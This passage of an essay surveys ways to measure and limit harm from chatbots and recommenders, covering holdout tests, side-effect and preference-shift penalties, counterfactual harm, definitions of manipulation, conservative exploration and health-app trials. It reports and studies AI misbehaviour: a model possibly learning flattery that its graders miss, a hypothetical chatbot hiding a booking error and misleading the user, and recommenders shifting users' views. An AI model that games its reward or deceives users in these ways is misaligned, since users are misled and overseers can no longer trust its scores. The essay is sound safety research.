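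The drawback of a holdout is that its users miss the improvements, which may include safety fixes. In the October 2025 tests, psychiatrists and psychologists found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Anyone kept on GPT-4o for comparison would have gone without that protection. A company would need a rule for ending a holdout early. Even then, the results come after most users already have the new version.

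Measures that play no part in training are harder to game, but a company can easily lose this independence. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy, used the scores as a reward in training, and then reported that sycophancy had fallen. Much of the improvement is probably real, since it also appeared in live traffic. But if similar graders produced both the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to write flattery that the graders don't recognise.

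A harder test that OpenAI published two months later also shows how little a good sycophancy score covers. On difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards only 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad replies, so neither figure applies to ordinary use. After GPT-6 Astra had finished training, OpenAI built several of the tests it used to check whether the model respects restrictions. This is a better safeguard, but somebody must keep inventing new tests, and each one loses some of its value once engineers start training models to pass it.

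None of these scores measures what happened to the people who read the replies. In response to the October figures, the technology newsletter Platformer said it hoped to see later data on whether the harms themselves had become less common.

Reports of single severe events can reveal dangers that averages would not show. In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. At the time, the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for users in distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

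A company can't tell from fifty cases among hundreds of millions of users how common such crises are or whether the chatbot caused them. But it can learn a lot from one case. It can check which version the person had and, with permission, run the same messages through other versions to see whether their replies would have been safer, without exposing anyone to a new risk.

Searching everyone's conversations for such cases has greater drawbacks, because it invades privacy and most of the messages it flags are false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand other messages. In a million messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 that show such signs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about eleven irrelevant private messages for every relevant one.

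Companies should also follow up with people who leave, because leaving them out of the data can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two versions of a chatbot. The old version harms 25, who all stay. The new one harms 50, and 30 of those quit before the company sends out a survey. If everyone who remains answers, the survey finds harm in 2.5% of the old group and only 2.1% of the new one, so the more harmful version looks safer. Contacting a random sample of the people who left would correct some of this, but many won't reply, some will have asked the company to delete their data, and someone who left because a chatbot frightened them may not want to hear from its maker.

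Experienced testers can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's did, but they also make mistakes. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, while coin tosses would agree half the time. Testers who can block a launch will therefore sometimes hold back a good update. That seems better than discovering a harmful update's faults after releasing it to hundreds of millions of people, since a good update can still go out a few weeks later.

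Keeping that power when it costs the company money is harder. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers whose managers have such a goal will find it awkward to object to a version that people love. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

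## Where to draw the line when nothing physical marks it

Testers with the power to block a launch still need to know which harms should make them use it. The engineers who ran the gas turbine had a number for this. A reward below −1 meant damage, and the equations showed which states made such a reward unavoidable. Nobody has a number like that for a person. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, which give different answers about ordinary cases such as these:

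- A user gets too many reminders and unsubscribes for good.
- A chatbot can't complete a booking, hides the error and talks the user out of the trip. The user is pleased with the advice.
- A recommender's user slowly comes to prefer extreme political content, and enjoys it.
- A smoker asks a chatbot for help and quits.

Most people would probably want to prevent the lost booking and the drift towards extreme content. They would consider the lost subscriber a nuisance and the smoker's recovery a success.

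### A floor under the reward

The turbine's rule, a threshold τ that no reward may fall below, is the easiest to copy. If the reward is the number of times a user opens the app each week and τ is 1, unsubscribing counts as fatal. But the user who gave up the trip leaves a good rating, and the fan of extreme content clicks more than before, so neither comes near the threshold. The smoker might come near it, because people in withdrawal are irritable and may rate the chatbot badly for a week or two.

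The rule fails because the system has changed the person who supplies the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), describes an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the first dose of conspiracy content earns a reward of −100. After that he likes it, and each further dose earns +100. A system that maximises total reward will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

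A threshold of −50 would stop this, because Bob objects so strongly. But suppose the system could convert him in ten mild steps that each earn −10. Every step would pass, and Bob would still be converted.

### What is still within reach

Losing something for good seems closer to what makes a state fatal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, measures how far a system has put other states out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

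$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes states that take longer to reach count for less. The *relative reachability* penalty compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing:

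$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\right)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all the states in $S$. The system's reward becomes its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets how much the loss matters.

Suppose the reminders app has three states: reminders on, reminders muted, and app deleted. Muting or deleting takes a week, winning back a user who has muted takes ten weeks, and nobody who deletes the app returns. With γ at 0.9 and "reminders on" as the baseline, the penalty is 0.22 for muting and 0.63 for deletion. A cruder measure, based only on whether the system can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so a robot that has broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking more.

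People change irreversibly all the time, and often for the better. A child who learns to read can't go back to seeing letters only as shapes. Reading also opens up many new states, but the formula ignores them because it counts only losses. The penalty for one lost state among thousands would be small, but it would still count against a change that is good for the child.

Using the starting state as the baseline causes another problem, because growing up then counts as a loss and the system has a reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant robot that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from irreversibly eating it.

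A robot penalized for departing from what would have happened without it may save a vase from falling off a belt, earn its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken by default. A chatbot with the same penalty could help someone stop smoking, earn its reward, and then have a reason to get them smoking again.

Restarting the comparison at every step removes that reason but creates another problem, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Once a robot has left a door open and the wind is about to knock over a vase, the broken vase becomes the default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a chatbot that had persuaded somebody to stop taking their medicine would have no reason to persuade them to start again.

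### How the person would have changed anyway

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare a user's preferences with those the user would have developed without the recommender. They don't try to define a bad change. Instead they list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, which form a *trust region*, and treat anything far outside it as a reason to investigate. The distance is

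$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

Both terms measure the value of the items the user chose under recommender π. The first uses the user's current preferences, $u_t^{\pi}$, and the second uses the preferences they would have had under the safe shift, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$. If someone now rates their videos 8 out of 10 but would otherwise have rated them 2, each video adds 6 to the distance.

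One safe shift is no change. Another is the "natural" shift, which the researchers approximate by showing users random items. In a simulation, they trained recommenders to maximise the value of users' choices, judged either by users' current preferences alone or by their current, initial and natural preferences together. Some recommenders looked only one step ahead and others planned further. The table gives the average value per user of what 1,000 simulated users chose.

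| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users were most satisfied with the long-term recommender without a penalty, but judged by their earlier preferences, what they were watching had no value. The penalty largely fixed this problem. The penalised recommender's high sum is unsurprising, since it was optimised for that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would consider a 30% fall, from 7.49 to 5.28, slight.

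A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each. Recommenders trained with this model still ranked in the right order. But the model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-term recommender when the true figure was 3.36, so it greatly overrated the recommender that was most important to catch. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain by manipulating users.

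A natural shift isn't always a good one. Without the recommender, some people would still drift towards extreme content, and most smokers would keep smoking. It is also unclear what "without the recommender" means for somebody who would otherwise use a rival's app.

### Parts of a person that are off limits

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), aims to remove a system's incentive to change people, instead of measuring the change. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what that part should be like and a system could do damage by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example, since ranking them may be unethical and designers therefore can't simply reward a system for producing the right ones.

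The remedy is to give the system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that follows action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the one that would follow a default action $\bar a$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_a)\right]$$

where $U$ is the total reward. Suppose a useful reminder adds 0.3 openings a week. A guilt-inducing one adds 0.1 because it is a reminder and 0.5 because it makes the user anxious. Ordinary training prefers guilt, by 0.6 to 0.3. If anxiety is delicate, training holds it at the level it would have had without a message, and the useful reminder wins by 0.3 to 0.1.

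This *path-specific objective* doesn't prevent accidents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path. But if that agent sometimes acts at random, as exploring systems do, it may push the person in by accident and then take the short path. Similarly, an app that made a user anxious during a random trial would adapt to the user's anxiety and have no particular incentive to calm them down.

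Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Their simulated recommender didn't meet this condition, because its users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

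The method also needs a simulation of the user or strong assumptions, since experiments can't isolate these effects over more than one step. Designers have to choose what counts as delicate. If they include the desire for a cigarette, the chatbot gets no reward for reducing that desire.

### Who would have been better off

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this into a quantity. In simplified form, the expected harm of action $a$, compared with a default action $\bar a$, is

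$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a\right)\right]$$

where $U_a$ is how well off a person is after $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ is how well off the same person would have been after the default. Because the formula never goes below zero for anyone, one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, but half of the people the second one kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients while the first harms nobody.

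A randomised trial of either treatment would find 50% survival without it and 80% with it, however many patients took part. Those figures are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. An A/B test of a product likewise cannot show what share of users a change harms, since nobody uses both versions at the same moment.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances. Such objectives include user ratings and expert penalties. A company that has adjusted its reward until the product seems safe therefore can't assume the reward will stay safe.

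A newer version, from Li, Wu and Shi (2026) in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is built for decisions made in sequence. It gives an action the value

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot \Pr\left(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t\right)$$

Here $Y_t(a)$ is the person's outcome, $a'$ is a reference action and $X_t$ is what the system knows about the person. The probability is the *harm rate*, the share of similar people whom $a$ leaves worse off than $a'$ would have. In an example with four patients and two decisions, always operating gives the best total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of one half. Operating only at the first decision gives 29, with an average harm rate of one quarter. If a designer subtracts β times the average harm rate from the total, operating only at the first decision scores higher once β exceeds 4.

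The harm rate depends on how strongly a person's outcomes under the two actions are correlated, which no data can reveal. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and $a$ is better than $a'$ by one standard deviation on average. Then $a$ harms 24% of people if the two outcomes are unrelated, but about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion holds. The harm rate also counts trivial and ruinous losses equally, so they define a separate measure for the size of the loss.

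### Which self decides

All these methods need somebody to say what "better off" means, and the obvious candidate is the person concerned. But people change their minds, sometimes because of the system. The 2024 paper about Bob models this with a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which replaces the single reward function in the usual model of trial and error with a family of them, $R_\theta$. Here θ stands for the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The value of an event then depends on which of the person's states of mind is used to judge it.

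Most recommenders in effect let the current self judge each moment, which is why converting Bob is rewarded. Letting the final self judge everything is worse, because any influence is then acceptable as long as the person ends up content. Letting the initial self judge everything can lock people into views they would have outgrown, even though it seems safer. It can also make them miserable, as in another of the paper's examples, where an assistant turns Derek into a poet because that was his great ambition, and he hates being one.

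Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals is to act only when every self would prefer the result to having no system:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob. It may also rule out helping the smoker, because the self that is craving a cigarette at eleven at night is one of the selves with a veto.

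Mathematics can't settle where to draw the line, because a good change and a bad one can have identical numbers. A smoker who resents being nagged, quits anyway, and is later delighted would show the same early objection and later approval as Bob. If people judge the two cases differently, it must be because of something the model leaves out, such as whether the person's new opinion is true or how the system brought it about.

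### Manipulation as the line

Definitions of manipulation deal with how a system influences someone. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort them by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to change a person if doing so can raise its reward. That isn't enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on the incentive. It has *intent* if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards some objective. Intent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. One sign of it is that the system would adapt if its actions affected people differently.

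Carroll and colleagues see a reason to require intent for manipulation. Without that requirement, a covert and harmful action that a system tried once while exploring would count as manipulation, although it seems more like an accident. But if a product never stops learning, nobody can identify when its actions stop being accidents. The first guilt-inducing reminder is an accident, but after months of training that favours such messages, the ten-thousandth is part of a systematic pattern, and no single nightly update caused the change. The person who got the first message may also have felt just as bad as the people who got later ones.

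The most influential account of manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018), defines it as hidden influence, which undermines people's control over their own decisions. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative but obvious. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, while others define it as trickery that leads people into faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons. A guilt-inducing reminder is clearly pressure and isn't hidden, and it may also be trickery if the guilt is undeserved. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that covertness is a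 good proxy for manipulation but sometimes backfires.

Another common test, whether an influence bypasses reason, counts too many things as manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work on the emotions and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. Manipulation also doesn't always cause harm. For example, changing the default on a form can greatly increase the number of organ donors by exploiting people's inertia.

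The booking case fits almost every definition of manipulation, because the chatbot hides the error and gives the user a misleading reason to stay at home. The drift towards extreme content may fit none of them, because the user sees every recommendation and the recommender may only have been predicting clicks. Manipulation is therefore a good reason to object to what a system did, but banning it would not prevent some of the worst outcomes.

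### The criteria side by side

The table shows whether each case crosses the line under each criterion. It lists the person's judgements before and after the change separately because they often conflict.

| Criterion | Unsubscribes | Talked out of a booking | Comes to prefer extreme content | Quits smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward threshold | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, during withdrawal |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Only once the trip has sold out | Unclear | Barely |
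| Distance from natural change | No | Yes | Yes, unless the user was heading there anyway | Yes |
| Delicate state | No | Yes | Only if the system gains by it | Yes, if craving is delicate |
| Counterfactual harm | Slightly, if the reminders were useful | Yes, if the trip would have been good | Depends on what "better off" means | No, for most people |
| Own judgement, before | No | Yes | Probably | No |
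| Own judgement, after | No | Not until the user learns of the error | No | No |

The reward threshold ranks the cases in almost exactly the reverse of the right order. It is strictest about the subscriber, who was free to leave and is happy to have left. Relative reachability has the same fault because it measures what the system can still bring about, so it counts a customer beyond the system's reach as a severe loss. A measure of the user's remaining options would count unsubscribing as almost no loss, since the user can sign up again in a minute.

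Distance from natural change separates the subscriber from the two bad cases, but it doesn't separate those cases from the smoker. The person's earlier judgement does, because the smoker asked for help and nobody asked for the other changes. This test gives the wrong answer for Derek, and for anyone who would have been grateful for a change they didn't request. Counterfactual harm is closest to what most people mean by damage, but it is the hardest to observe.

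### What a company could measure

The most practical combination seems to be distance from natural change and the person's earlier judgement. A company could ask new users what they would and wouldn't like to change about themselves, and withhold the feature from a random group of them. After some months it would ask everyone the same questions again. A change needs attention if the feature's users hadn't asked for it and it is larger among them than in the group without the feature. This method gives the expected answer in all four cases, although the booking case needs a quicker version, with researchers asking what the user wants before and after a single conversation.

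*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes such a short-term approach and uses shifts in belief to judge whether a warning interface protects people. The approach is appealing partly because researchers can measure a small shift without doing anyone lasting harm.

Comparison with a holdout can show that a recommender moved its users by a tenth of a point on average, but not which of them would have moved anyway. People's stated wishes are also imperfect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, but point out that their answers may conflict with its commercial interest.

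Irreversible steps are easier to observe than states of mind. A company can't compute which states of a person's life are still reachable, but it can often see that somebody has sent money, deleted an account or announced that they are stopping their medicine. It could make a short list of such steps and compare how often users take them with how often similar users of another version do. This would combine a rough measure of reversibility with a rough measure of harm, though it would miss whatever people never mention.

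The concept of delicate state belongs at the design stage, because it concerns what the system gains rather than what happened to anyone. Engineers can check whether a system exploits such a state by retraining it in a simulation where it can't affect its users, as Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed. Outsiders may also be able to learn something from behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to estimate roughly, from a system's decisions, how much harm the system expects them to do compared with a baseline. The estimate is useful only if the system's expectations are accurate.

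### Degrees of risk

Almost everything in these formulas is a matter of degree, including how far someone has changed, how long it would take to change back, and how likely they are to be worse off. A sharp line discards most of this information. A system that must keep the chance of harm below 5% gains nothing by reducing it from 4.9% to 0.5%, so it will often stay just under the limit. Williams and colleagues' filter had a similar effect, since their chatbots became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

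A sharp line also forbids things worth doing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot making an omelette. If it must never do anything irreversible, it can't break an egg, whatever the reward. If it instead receives a penalty for irreversible steps, it will break eggs for an omelette and still walk around a vase that is slightly in its way. Similarly, a chatbot could help somebody leave a job they hate but not push them to resign after one bad afternoon.

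Giving up a little benefit can prevent a lot of harm, but a limit set in advance would probably miss that opportunity. Richens and colleagues used clinical trial results to calculate doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day. A somewhat lower dose did 90% less harm and was only 2% less effective. Nobody knows whether reminders or flattery involve a similar trade-off, but a company that only checked whether it was under a limit would have no reason to find out.

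With a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm, and a company that earns money from the reward will be tempted to set β low. A flat prohibition is better for a few outcomes, such as helping a person plan a suicide, because death is irreversible and no gain in engagement could justify making it more likely. A chatbot's part in such a plan is also often visible in a single conversation, so a company can enforce the prohibition without working out what the person would otherwise have wanted.

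## Ways to explore within limits

A chatbot that is banned from helping someone plan a suicide can still try many other things. When a reminders app first tries sending three reminders a day, it has to send them to someone. Trust regions and path-specific objectives govern how a system may change people. Other methods restrict the trials themselves, by capping the harm they may cause, requiring someone's approval, or running them on simulated users.

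### A budget for losses

A *conservative bandit* may explore only while its total reward stays close to what an established option, the *baseline*, would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its website's revenue at any point. If the baseline earns $\mu_0$ on average and the company accepts losing a share α, the limit is

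$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \geq\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen on occasion $s$.

Suppose the baseline yields a reward of 0.5 per interaction and the permitted loss is 5%. Over 1,000 interactions the baseline would yield 500, so the system may lose 25, which allows 50 interactions with zero reward. They can't all come at the start, because the limit applies at every moment. Each baseline interaction yields 0.025 more than the required 0.475, and an interaction with zero reward falls 0.475 short, so the system needs 19 baseline interactions before each one with zero reward.

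Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm that first picks the option with the highest plausible reward. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice, and uses the baseline instead if the estimate is negative. The algorithm counts a message that nobody has received yet as worthless in this estimate until results show otherwise. The limit therefore slows learning, and Wu and colleagues prove that some extra loss of reward is unavoidable in the worst case.

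The system needs to know the baseline's average reward or learn it along the way. It then meets the limit with whatever probability the designer chooses, provided that the averages stay fixed. But people's responses change. After three annoying messages, someone may also ignore the ordinary daily reminder, which then no longer earns 0.5. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when a system's actions have lasting effects, going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away. It adds that a system can meet a limit on average reward and still receive low rewards in practice. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the limit to the rewards the system actually receives. This is stricter, but it doesn't help if the reward is a user rating and users rate flattery highly.

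### A limit for each person

This limit allows all 50 failures to fall on one person. Suppose the 1,000 interactions belong to 20 people with 50 each. The system could give 19 of them the baseline every time and the twentieth nothing but failures, and it would still earn exactly 475.

The limit also allows more losses as the product improves. If the system finds an option that earns 0.7 per interaction, 321 of the 1,000 interactions could earn nothing before the total fell below 475, because the majority's gains would offset a few people's losses.

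The obvious repair is to give every person $i$ a separate limit:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t_i}\mu_{i,s}\ \geq\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{0,i}\,t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of interactions the person has had so far, $\mu_{i,s}$ is the average reward of what the system chose for them on occasion $s$, and $\mu_{0,i}$ is what the baseline would earn with them. If every person's limit holds, the limit on the company's total holds too, but the total can stay within its limit while some people's limits are broken. In the example, each person can now lose at most 1.25 units over 50 interactions. That allows two failures, neither of them in the first 19 interactions, so somebody who opens the app only a dozen times would never receive a message that might be worthless.

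The difficulty is estimating $\mu_{0,i}$, because nobody knows how a new user would respond to the baseline. A company could start with the average for similar users, but that would be least accurate for unusual people, including some who need protection.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a still stricter rule: each choice's expected reward must be at least a fixed share of the baseline's. In the example, the system could not send a message with an expected reward below 0.475. It can follow this rule only if it can predict a new message's reward from the rewards of similar messages. Even then, a message that someone ignores and a message that ends a marriage may both score zero.

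### Asking before acting

Later gains cannot make up for an irreversible mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe and score each action by its chance of avoiding one. These chances multiply, so a system that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. They prove that, without further assumptions, there are situations in which any algorithm must either consult a human mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

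A later paper gives a simple picture of the problem. One of two untried actions leads to heaven and the other to hell, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that a system can cope if what the mentor advises in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. It works like this:

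1. The system picks a tentative action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. It looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks, and does what the mentor would do.
4. Now and then it also asks in familiar situations, to improve its guesses.

Over a long enough period, the system's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions it needs to ask about falls towards zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Because the system never sees the reward and learns only from the mentor, it can't discover that flattery earns good ratings. This also prevents it from discovering anything useful that the mentor doesn't know.

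The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. Describing a person would take far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

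This is harder with people, because two users may type the same sentence, one as a joke and one in despair, and look identical on every feature the system has. The guarantee also depends on the mentor recognizing the danger. A backup driver can see the lorry ahead, but a clinician who reads one message can't see that its author hasn't slept for three days. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations often disagreed with each other.

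### Imagined behaviour and simulated users

A system can also learn what to avoid from cases that never happened. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the system makes up sequences of behaviour and a user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. These include sequences whose reward it can't predict confidently and sequences it predicts will score very well. Labelling the high-scoring ones can expose a faulty reward before anyone uses it. In a simple navigation task with a trap, the system learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any during this training, and the finished agent avoided the trap. Agents that learned only from real trials failed 75% of the time, because those trials started far from the trap and rarely reached it.

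The reminders app could do something similar by showing people a guilt-inducing message and asking whether they would want to receive it. That would record their judgement before the message could change it. But making up realistic cases requires a model of how the world responds to actions, and Reddy and colleagues trained their model on random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. Modelling how people respond to manipulation requires data from people who have been manipulated, and records of past failures would supply some. The labels in the experiments also came from simulated users who always knew the right answer, whereas a real person may not foresee how the tenth guilt-inducing message will feel.

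Trials can also use simulated users instead of real ones. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, tested a two-part recommender this way. One part gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user stays away and loses one for prolonged use. Each simulated user acts partly from habit and partly from planning, and a short session may turn into a long one with bad after-effects.

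With a recommender built only for engagement, users who found most of the content addictive mostly ended up behaving like addicts. Adding the second part made this less common, but many users eventually left altogether. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users stayed in a balanced pattern, alternating between short sessions and healthy activities. Livella and colleagues report that this version did not sacrifice engagement, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

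No simulated user was harmed in 200 runs per type of user. But the researchers had decided in advance what addiction looks like and when a session becomes too long, and a company wouldn't know either of these about its own users. The result supports trying the design on volunteers but isn't enough to justify launching it.

Simulators built from real data also have errors. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe a simulator for a walking app called HeartSteps. Its data came from Michigan, but the next trial enrolled people with high blood pressure in Seattle, used a different activity tracker, and included a measure of app use that the earlier data lacked. They advise designers to model such differences explicitly and to keep the data from people who lost interest. A simulator built only from those who stayed would greatly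 overestimate how many messages people will put up with.

### How health researchers limit each message

Exploration within limits is most developed in health apps. In the first HeartSteps trial, a *micro-randomised trial*, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion to be active. Because chance decides each message, researchers can compare the half hour after a suggestion with the half hour after none in the same people. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that the designers wanted people to see about two suggestions a day, to limit the burden and keep them from ignoring the messages. They expected people to miss one message in three, so they set the app to send an average of three a day.

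The second version learned when to send its walking suggestions. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, gave it a running measure of burden, the "dosage" $X$, which it updates at each of the five daily decision times:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it sent a suggestion since the last one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A day without messages lowers the dosage by about 23%. The higher the dosage, the more extra steps a suggestion must be expected to produce before the system is likely to send it. The system sends nothing when sensors indicate the person may be driving. When someone stops responding, the chance of a message goes down "to give the individual a break" (*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*). A system rewarded for bringing people back might try a more insistent message instead.

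*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, it decided whether to prompt each of 79 patients. Its reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently had many prompts. The app always kept the chance of a prompt between 20% and 80% so that researchers could analyse the results afterwards. Even a patient whom prompts didn't help would therefore get at least 28 of them on average.

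A review board approved the trial, and the researchers registered the design beforehand. They wanted to avoid changing the algorithm midway, so they specified a fallback for each kind of fault.

| Fault in Oralytics | People affected | What the app did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning system down, twice | 23 and 24 | Followed the last schedule saved on the phone |
| Its own database unreadable, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Decided each prompt by a virtual coin toss |
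| Data on app use missing or malformed, twice | 1 each time | Stored the data but left them out of the learning |

The first fallback worked because the system sent each phone a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, not just for that day.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, compare this with MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to help 122 young adults use less cannabis. MiWaves emailed staff an urgent alarm if anyone had received messages at more than 80% or less than 20% of decision times in the past week. Monitoring never found an unreasonable number of messages in either trial, but other faults occurred. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list didn't change, so some people got the treatment meant for someone else. Engineers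 fixed the error within a day.

Even under these limits, Oralytics found good evidence, from the 72 patients with usable data, that evening prompts helped people who brushed badly and had received few prompts. Morning prompts didn't help people who already brushed almost ideally, used the app and had received several prompts. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the system saved each decision with its probability and the version of the code. A company would need this kind of record to trace a harm to a random trial.

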